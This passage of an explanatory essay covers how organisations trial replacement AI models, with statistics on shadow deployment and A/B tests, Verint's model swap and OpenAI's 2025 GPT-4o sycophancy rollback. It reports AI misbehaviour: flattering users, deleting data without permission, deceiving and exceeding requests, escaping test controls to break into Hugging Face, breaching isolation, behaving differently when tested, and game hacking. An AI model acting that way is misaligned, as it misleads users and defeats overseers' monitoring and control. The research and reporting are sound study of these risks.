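### Whether the candidate can tell

Replays of real conversations also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of cases in every group of conventional tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2's written reasoning also mentioned being tested in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of cases in a set of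 tests for scheming.

For chat, then, replays come close to meeting Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen's condition that a test should look just like the job. The evidence for agents is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, Sol's did in 2.8%, and the figure for the original records was 0.76%. A judge mistook Astra's simulated work for the real record 42.6% of the time.

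An automated monitor still flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, in fewer of Astra's tasks (34) than Sol's (73). Even if no task was flagged for both models, two equally safe models would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. Astra's advantage also held when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. However, a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so this does not fully rule out that recognising tests affected the result.

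In an earlier forecast for agents, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of Sol. But improving a forecasting method can make its past record harder to judge. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

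### How many clean cases rule out a failure

Sometimes the candidate makes no serious error in the whole trial. How much this proves depends on the number of cases. If the candidate fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

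*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean cases, the organisation can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.003%, it needs about 100,000 clean cases.

The rule of three assumes that the graders notice every failure. When OpenAI's researchers searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they more cautiously assumed that the search would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. These assumptions raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 20/*n*. Finding nothing new ruled out rates above about 0.003%, whereas the rule of three would have given 0.0004%.

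Shadow deployment is impractical for measuring very rare failures. Ruling out a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would take a trial of 30 million conversations in which it never occurred, and OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Testers have to look for such failures with prompts designed to provoke them.

A service that handles 5 million chats a month receives 100,000 in under 15 hours, but one with 1,000 requests a day would need more than three months. Grading may limit the test more than traffic does. At the $8 a case assumed earlier for expert comparison, grading 100,000 cases would cost $800,000, so in practice software does most of it, and software makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of failures, the organisation needs 125,000 clean cases instead of 100,000. If it wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand,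 100,000 good answers produce 100 false alarms for someone to check.

### Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to work with such graders when it replaced Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The model was nearing retirement, when a provider stops serving a model and requests to it fail. Verint used the model in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mainly helping call-centre staff find answers in company documents.

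*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint chose a successor model by comparing candidates offline on prepared test questions. Verint did not send the candidates copies of live chats, so the case shows how to screen and grade models but not how a shadow deployment performs.

| Step | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1. Vet models for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability | 11 models remained |
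| 2. Remove models that can't keep to the required output format | Two open-weight OpenAI models dropped out |
| 3. Measure correctness and how often each model declines to answer | Scores for the remaining nine |
| 4. Remove models that are less correct, slower or decline too often | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Gemma 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped out |
| 5. Check style, such as stock phrases like "according to the sources" | One model's reasoning mode dropped out |
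| 6. Choose by region, file handling, price and quality | Two of the last five models selected |

The team counted "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer, because a confident error harms customers more. Most ready-made graders treat them the same.

Three assessors marked a sample of answers by hand to check how far the automated graders could be trusted. On Verint's own test questions, the best grader passed 37 of the 40 answers the assessors judged correct, but also 5 of the 14 they judged wrong. A ready-made relevance grader passed about 81% of both the correct and the wrong answers, so its verdicts were no guide to correctness.

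The team then corrected the scores with Bayes' theorem. Let *T* be the chance that the grader passes a correct answer and *F* the chance that it passes a wrong one. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before grading, then

chance that a passed answer is correct = *T* / (*T* + *F*)

chance that a failed answer is correct = (1 − *T*) / (2 − *T* − *F*)

From the hand-marked sample, the team estimated *T* at 0.905 and *F* at 0.375. An answer the grader passed therefore counted as 71% likely to be correct, and one it failed as 13% likely. The team averaged these chances over all of a model's answers to get its corrected score. Because the hand-marked sample was small, they repeated the calculation many times with different plausible values of *T* and *F*, and reported the range that covered 90% of the results.

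The assumption of even odds is questionable, since the assessors had found 40 of 54 answers correct. This assumption pulls every model's score towards 50% and makes the gaps between models look smaller than they probably are. For example, the grader passed 82% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model, but the corrected score was 61%. The corrected scores are therefore more useful for ranking models than for judging how often each is right. The method also assumes that the grader makes the same errors with every model, which would not hold if the grader favoured models from its own family.

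Verint replaced one model with two, using Qwen3-32B as the main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work that involves files. On Verint's own questions, Qwen3-32B's estimated share of correct answers was 9.8 percentage points higher than the incumbent's (90% range 4.2 to 16.2), and Nova 2 Lite's was 4.9 points higher (90% range 0.2 to 10.1). Both models also answered faster than the incumbent. Rewriting the prompt brought no clear improvement, and Verint kept one close to the old version.

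The most accurate candidate, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had an estimated gain of 12.8 points but was not chosen. It cost more and was available in only one of the four non-US regions Verint compared, while Qwen3-32B was available in all four.

The small test sets may also have led Verint to reject good models. The final comparison used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public test set, and 51 of Verint's own. The team discarded a third set because it contained too few wrong answers to check the graders. Nova Lite and Gemma 3 both scored slightly above the incumbent, but with so few questions the uncertainty ranges also allowed for a decline, so the team rejected them.

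All the test questions were in English, although the system serves customers in several languages. Mirroring even one day of chats would have covered the other languages, along with unusual questions and response times at busy hours. But live questions have no prepared answers to grade against, so Verint would have had to check its graders by hand again before trusting them.

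## A/B tests, gradual rollout and return to the old model

A shadow deployment can't measure how users respond to the candidate model, because they never see its answers. An A/B test shows those answers to some users and measures what they do next, such as whether they follow the advice, ask a second question or give up and phone the company. The candidate also takes part in the whole conversation, whereas in a replay it usually adds one reply to a conversation that the incumbent has shaped.

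### Assigning users and choosing metrics

Engineers assign users to the two models at random so that both groups use the service at the same time and differ only by chance. Most other methods compare different people or different weeks. Users who volunteer for a new model are probably keener on AI than those who stay with the old one. If engineers move everyone on a Monday and compare the results with last week's, the new model may not be the cause of any difference, because results can change from week to week even under one model, as OpenAI's rates of misbehaviour did.

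Software usually assigns each user a model based on their account number, so that they keep the same model throughout the test. Assigning a model at random for each request gives more cases and works well for measuring speed or error rates. But if a user meets both models and then cancels a subscription, the analyst can't tell which model led to the cancellation.

Before the test starts, the organisation picks one main metric and a few others that must not get worse, such as complaints. An analyst who instead checks 20 unrelated metrics afterwards has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two identical models. The main metric should also be hard to raise without improving the service. A call centre might count chats that end without a human agent, but a model can raise that number by solving more problems or by making human agents harder to reach.

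### How many cases an A/B test needs

Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of cases in each group:

*n* ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the organisation wants to detect, and σ² is the metric's variance across cases. For a yes-or-no metric with success rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

The 16 comes from two conventions. Analysts usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference between identical models and want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors on the bell curve. Both groups' averages are uncertain, which doubles the variance of the difference between them, so the multiplier is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7.

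Suppose the incumbent resolves 50% of customers' problems, and the organisation wants to detect a change of one percentage point. Then σ² is 0.25, δ is 0.01, and

*n* ≈ 16 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 40,000

The test needs 40,000 cases in each group, or 80,000 in all, to detect a one-point difference. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting half a point takes 160,000 cases per group and detecting five points takes 1,600.

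An A/B test is less efficient than shadow deployment because each user gets only one model's answer, so the two models can't be compared on the same request. A service with 1,000 requests a day would need 80 days to collect 80,000 cases, and a newer candidate may have appeared by then. Small organisations can therefore detect only large differences between models this way.

An organisation can limit the risk by giving the candidate only 5% of the cases. This exposes about 21,000 people to the untried model instead of 40,000, but the test needs about 420,000 cases in total instead of 80,000 and takes more than five times as long.

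### False wins and early stopping

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) explains that the chance that a winning result is false depends on how often the candidates tested really are improvements. Many people mistake a 5% significance threshold for that chance. In 1,000 tests, suppose 100 candidates are better than the incumbent and 900 are no different. If the tests detect 80% of real improvements, 80 of the better candidates win. About 22 of the other 900 also win by luck, because 5% of them show a false difference and half of those differences favour the candidate. So 22 of the 102 winners, or 22%, are false. If a third of the candidates were better, the share would be 6%.

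Small tests are less reliable. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test of two web pages in which 3 of 82 visitors responded to the old page and 12 of 75 to the new one, an apparent improvement of 337% with a *p*-value of 0.009. They calculate that the test had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement, and that a win in such a test would be false 63% of the time even if a third of all ideas worked. New AI models are better than old ones more often than that, so a winning model deserves somewhat more trust than a winning web page, but a winning reworded prompt does not.

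Analysts also create false wins by checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they like what they see. The measured gap between two identical models fluctuates as cases arrive, so each check is another chance for it to cross the significance threshold by luck. In Miller's example, the success rate is 50% and there is no true difference. An analyst who checks after every observation, up to 150, and stops at the first significant result will find a false difference 26.1% of the time instead of 5%.

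The simplest way to avoid false positives from checking results early is to fix the number of cases in advance and wait until all are in. Medical researchers can't always wait, so they schedule interim checks beforehand and use a stricter threshold at each. By Miller's figures, an analyst who checks five times must require a reported significance of 1.4% to get an actual false-positive rate of 5%.

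### Users who affect one another

The calculations so far assume that one user's model doesn't affect another user's results. Suppose half the staff of a firm get the candidate and write better reports with it. Their colleagues read those reports and do better work too, so the measured difference is smaller than the true benefit. The measured difference can also be too large. If the candidate helps some sellers on a marketplace win customers from the rest, the test shows a large gain, but moving every seller to the candidate might not increase total sales.

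An organisation can reduce the problem by assigning whole teams, offices or cities to one model. That costs precision, because people in a team resemble one another. For teams of *m* people whose results have correlation *r*, the number of cases rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the 40,000 cases per group become 78,000.

### Raising the candidate's share in steps

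A gradual rollout might give the candidate model 1% of the work, then 5%, 25% and finally all of it. The organisation decides beforehand when to stop, for example if complaints rise by more than a tenth.

These checks are a form of peeking, but how much a false result matters depends on the decision. A false alarm about harm only delays a good model, so the organisation can check for harm as often as it likes. It should be much stricter before concluding that the candidate is better.

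Small steps protect users well from common faults and poorly from rare ones. Consider a service with 100,000 requests a day and a candidate that makes a serious error once in 10,000 requests:

| Candidate's share | Requests a day | Average errors a day | Chance of at least one error in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10 | over 99% |

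If the organisation spends one day at 1% and one at 5%, it has only a 45% chance of encountering even one error before the candidate model handles 25% of the work. Ten days at each step would almost certainly produce one, but an error that looks like a good answer would go unnoticed at every step.

### What a rollback needs

To roll back, an organisation needs access to the old model, enough hardware to run it at full load, and the prompts and settings used with it. The organisation can also roll back partially, returning only the risky cases to the old model.

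Returning to the old model doesn't undo what the new one has already done. A customer keeps a mistaken refund, and a user who quit a job on the new model's advice has still quit. A rollout is therefore much easier to reverse when the model mostly writes drafts for people to check than when it acts on its own.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's most instructive failure with these methods was an update to GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed its trials, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days. Sycophancy means trying to please the user at the expense of honesty or good judgement.

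The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which various reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

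OpenAI then put the candidate through its usual review. Offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the candidate, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

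Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". In this case, some of them thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these few people's impressions against the update's good metrics and chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health. After two days of watching user feedback and internal signals, it concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April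 it began returning all users to the earlier version. The switch took about 24 hours because OpenAI moved traffic carefully to keep the service stable.

### A quick reversal of a bad decision

The reversal is good evidence that AI models will stay easy to replace. OpenAI went from full release to full rollback in about four days and restored the old version exactly as it had been. A board that regrets appointing a new chief executive can't bring back the previous one over a weekend with the senior team intact.

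The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. Both versions of the model came from the same company, which still had the old one available. The new version had been in full use for only three days when the rollback began, so hardly anyone could have built prompts or working habits around it. The case is evidence that a developer can cheaply undo a recent replacement, but we can infer little from it about the cost of leaving a model after two years.

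The trial itself supports the critics, because it approved the worse model. More users in the A/B test would not have helped if the metric rewarded the fault. Suppose the incumbent gives helpful answers 80% of the time, and users press thumbs-up for 90% of its helpful answers and 20% of its unhelpful ones. Its approval rate is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%

A flattering candidate is helpful only 76% of the time, but users now approve of half its unhelpful answers. Its approval rate is

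0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 80.4%

With 40,000 ratings per group, the candidate's lead would be about 15 times its standard error, so the less helpful model would almost certainly win the test.

OpenAI made a misleading test result more likely by using thumbs-up ratings both to train the candidate model and to judge it. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in an approval test, whether or not it has become more useful. An organisation can guard against this by keeping at least one important measure out of training, such as expert grades or whether the user's problem returned a week later.

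Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a software developer's commentary on OpenAI's account, argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting tests and metrics overrule the vibe checks. That reverses the usual advice in the field. Kohavi, Henne and Sommerfield (2007), in *Practical Guide to Controlled Experiments on the Web*, urged companies to listen to customers rather than to the "HiPPO", the highest-paid person's opinion, and OpenAI was listening to its customers in April 2025 when it made the decision Willison criticizes.

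Willison is probably right about this launch, but it is less clear how much weight testers' impressions should get in general. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If they feel that way about half of all candidates, a veto would block many good ones. A more modest rule would treat their unease as a reason to delay the launch and build a test for whatever bothers them. Here that might have taken a few weeks and caught the problem.

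The episode also showed that organisations relying on someone else's model may not get to test its replacement. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. Firms whose staff used ChatGPT therefore had no chance to run their own trials before the model changed.

### OpenAI's release rules since then

OpenAI said that behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

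Fortune (2025) reported on 16 April, just before the update, that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for a related risk, their power to persuade or manipulate people, and would rely on usage rules and monitoring after release. Those tests concerned things like propaganda and election interference and might well have missed a flattering chatbot, but relying on monitoring exposes users to a risk before the company can detect it.

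OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets separate release rules for the gravest risks. The company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough therefore also run the company that wants to sell it. Fortune noted that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

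A model rated "Critical" can still be released. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

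On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the faults emerged in internal testing and that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help.

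This time OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to block a launch over a fault in behaviour, even though the model had strong commercial appeal. GPT-6 Astra stayed in service, so users lost nothing they already had. But OpenAI already knew to look for deception, so the cancellation is weaker evidence that it would catch a fault nobody had thought to test for, as happened with sycophancy in the April 2025 release.

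OpenAI also began to apply stages to candidates long before the public sees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the details. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage:

- During research, the model runs in isolation from the internet, and OpenAI monitors everything it produces.
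- Staff then use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before this stage OpenAI tests the model's behaviour, partly by replaying old coding tasks as in Deployment Simulation.
- Before public release, OpenAI tests the model further and looks again at the alerts from staff use. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

Isolation comes first because a trial can itself do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their controls during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its rules for training, testing and release as a result. It later argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a structured case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Frontier Governance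 Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, also covers some models that only its staff use, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

Staff use is like the first small step of a rollout, because employees try the model on real tasks and can report problems directly. But OpenAI's employees don't represent ChatGPT's users well. Many of them write code at work, whereas the GPT-4o update did much of its harm in personal conversations. OpenAI admitted that people's growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

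OpenAI has also become faster at stopping a model. On 20 September 2026, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. A central control system can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay in September came before anyone gave that order, while people worked out what was happening. The system covers only research jobs, which OpenAI can switch off. With a public model, OpenAI has to move users to another model without interrupting the service, which is why the GPT-4o rollback took a day.

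## What a parallel trial cannot show about a model with wide responsibility

Most of the trials described so far judged single replies, short conversations or coding tasks. A chief executive's decisions interact for years, so the comparison with chief executives matters most for models whose decisions do the same, such as one that runs a manufacturer's purchasing by choosing suppliers, setting order sizes and negotiating contracts. Such a model is as cheap to copy as any other, but a trial reveals much less about it.

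### Results that arrive after many decisions

Suppose the manufacturer runs a candidate in shadow deployment. In the first week the incumbent orders 1,000 motors, while the candidate would have ordered 600. In the second week both models are given data from a warehouse that holds the incumbent's 1,000 motors. The candidate never deals with the shortage, or benefits from the savings, that its own order would have produced. After a year the manufacturer has 52 weekly recommendations from the candidate, all based on a warehouse that the incumbent ran.

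This matters less for chat. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of a conversation instead of one reply did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

Off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods for estimating one decision-maker's results from another's records. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the incumbent acted as the candidate would have. For each decision, the analyst divides the candidate's probability of making that choice by the incumbent's. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) defines a record's weight as the product of these ratios over all its decisions. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the recorded results.

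For example, suppose the incumbent picks each of two suppliers half the time, and the candidate would pick the first 66% of the time. The ratio is 0.66/0.50 = 1.32 when the incumbent picked the first supplier and 0.34/0.50 = 0.68 when it picked the second. The ratios average 1, so the estimate is right on average. Its noise depends on the average squared ratio, known as the second moment:

0.5 × 1.32² + 0.5 × 0.68² ≈ 1.1

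If the same odds apply to every decision, the second moments multiply. After 10 decisions the result is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. After 100 decisions it is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Dividing the number of records by this figure roughly estimates how many are usable. An analyst with 10,000 records effectively has about 3,900 for a job of 10 decisions and less than one for a job of 100.

The problem gets worse the more the models differ. If the incumbent picks the first supplier half the time and the candidate always would, the only useful records are those in which the incumbent picked the first supplier every time. That is about one record in 1,000 for 10 decisions and one in 10³⁰ for 100. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error can double with each extra decision. If the incumbent never makes the choice that the candidate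 would make, its records can't be used to evaluate the candidate.

One way to reduce the noise is to count fewer decisions. State-based importance sampling leaves decisions that don't affect the result out of the weight. If only 10 of the 100 decisions matter, the second moment falls from 13,800 to 2.6. Another approach treats a planned series of actions as a single decision. Both require the analyst to know how the job divides up, which is hard in purchasing, where a small change in payment terms might lose a supplier two years later. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that two other popular refinements don't always reduce the noise, though under some conditions they make it grow much more slowly than exponentially.

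With a doubly robust estimator, the analyst predicts the result of each decision from the records and uses the weights only to correct errors in the predictions. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. Good predictions also make it less noisy, because the weights have little to correct. If the predictions are poor, an estimate from 100 decisions keeps most of the noise that the weights cause.

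A simulator tests more than a parallel trial does, because the candidate's choices affect the situations it faces next. OpenAI's simulated coding tools suggest that this is practical when the job is done in software. A purchasing simulator would also have to predict how suppliers respond to a tougher negotiator, but the company only has records of how they responded to the incumbent.

The manufacturer can also give the candidate a small part of the actual job, such as running one product line. This is probably the most informative option, because the candidate's choices have real consequences. But the manufacturer still has to wait for those consequences to appear, and it can't learn from this trial how the candidate would divide money between product lines.

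### Decisions that a company makes once

A board considering a merger can ask the incumbent model and five candidates for advice on the same afternoon. It can compare their proposals but not their outcomes, because the company either merges or doesn't, and there is no second copy of it to serve as a control group.

The outcome of a single merger is weak evidence of how good the adviser is. Suppose a good adviser's mergers succeed 60% of the time and a poor one's 40%, and the board starts out thinking the adviser is equally likely to be either. One success raises the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to only 60%. That chance passes 95% once the adviser has eight more successes than failures, which would take a good adviser about 40 mergers on average.

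A board can learn faster by scoring the forecasts behind a proposal. A merger proposal depends on many predictions, such as whether regulators will approve the deal and how many customers will leave, and each can be right or wrong on its own. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) scored three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, while the combined forecast of people on the prediction site Metaculus scored 0.084.

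Questions about past events can be scored immediately, but a model may have read the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models answered them correctly with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the models' scores worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248, barely better than always answering 50%. The filter exaggerates the decline in performance because it removes only questions that every model got right. Still, a board that tests candidate models on famous past mergers may mostly be testing their memory.

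Scoring forecasts also leaves part of the decision untested. If the company rejects the merger, nobody can check a prediction of what the merger would have earned. Boards face the same limits with human advisers, so AI is no worse here, but it loses much of the advantage that copying gave it elsewhere. A board can still ask a model the same question many times with the facts slightly changed, and see whether its advice changes for good reasons.

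### Candidates that recognise the trial

Replays of real chats give a model few clues that it is being tested. A test for a job with wide responsibility is harder to disguise, because the organisation has to stage the rare situations that matter most. A request to approve a billion-dollar acquisition is a clue to a model that has only bought motors. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of tests depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

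Newer models recognise staged tests more often. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to the overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect its tests to yield much evidence about the model's alignment. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found that awareness rises steadily with size among 15 open models (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*).

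Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss much of its awareness of testing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) on six open models. In every model, the probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the probes hardly predicted which outputs would. The probes may be measuring something simpler than awareness, since *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of test questions.

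Recognising a test matters for a trial only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic tested this by suppressing internal patterns linked to awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing some of these patterns in Sonnet 4.5 led to fewer mentions of testing and more misaligned behaviour. In Opus 4.6, suppressing one pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour and suppressing the others had much less effect, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, an online discussion thread.

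But suppression may weaken a model's caution directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) held 5,000 neurons linked to evaluation awareness in the model QwQ-32B at their ordinary level of activity. Mentions of testing almost disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. The missing mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. The same cause could explain some of the effect Anthropic saw.

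In other experiments, researchers edit the model's written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two with different results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on open models' answers. Other work measures the compliance gap, which is the difference in how often a model obeys requests in different settings. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1%.

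A model's behavior may also depend on which kind of test it thinks it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its abilities than when it suspected a safety test. This is a correlation, and the wording of a request could influence both the suspicion and the answer. Models also don't always behave better in tests. When Xiong and colleagues rewrote test prompts to resemble ordinary use, deceptive answers fell by about 25% on average.

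A parallel trial can mislead an organisation choosing between models if one model recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose both misbehave in 2% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but in only 0.5% of the tests they recognise. If the incumbent recognises 10% of the trial tasks as tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 1.85%. If the candidate recognises 60%, its rate is 1.1%, so it looks about 40% safer even though the two are equally safe.

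A model can still behave differently in a test after researchers remove mentions of testing from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to write code with more type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) when a task looked like a test. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, a behavioural gap of 7.0% remained in one model and 65.3% in the other.

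Changing the trial's setup may work better. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness disappeared when the researchers removed instructions telling models to reflect on their own thinking. An organisation can also run the incumbent model through the trial and compare its behaviour there with its record in real work, which shows how much the trial distorts that model's behaviour. It can't make this comparison for the candidate until the candidate has done real work.

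### Flaws that the candidates share

Comparing two models shows where they disagree, so it cannot reveal a mistake that both make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using answers from more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An organisation is likely to shortlist the most accurate models, which are also the most likely to share errors.

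Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of the three companies' models. At that level, averaging all three models' forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the correlation comes from improbable events rather than flaws in the models, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when such an event happens. Even so, Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

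An organisation may train the candidate on the incumbent's answers to carry over what the incumbent learned in fine-tuning, but this can add to the overlap. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that such training can transfer traits that do not appear in the answers, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model.

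Later experiments transferred more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board, and then trained students on number sequences from that teacher. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a female name. After training on numbers, the student did so for 23.5% of such requests and for none with male names. An organisation that tested the student only on requests without female names would have missed the rule.

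It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and usually when they changed the standing instructions. For instance, one student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals under the instructions used in training, but in 12.9% with no instructions, close to the original model's 8.9%.

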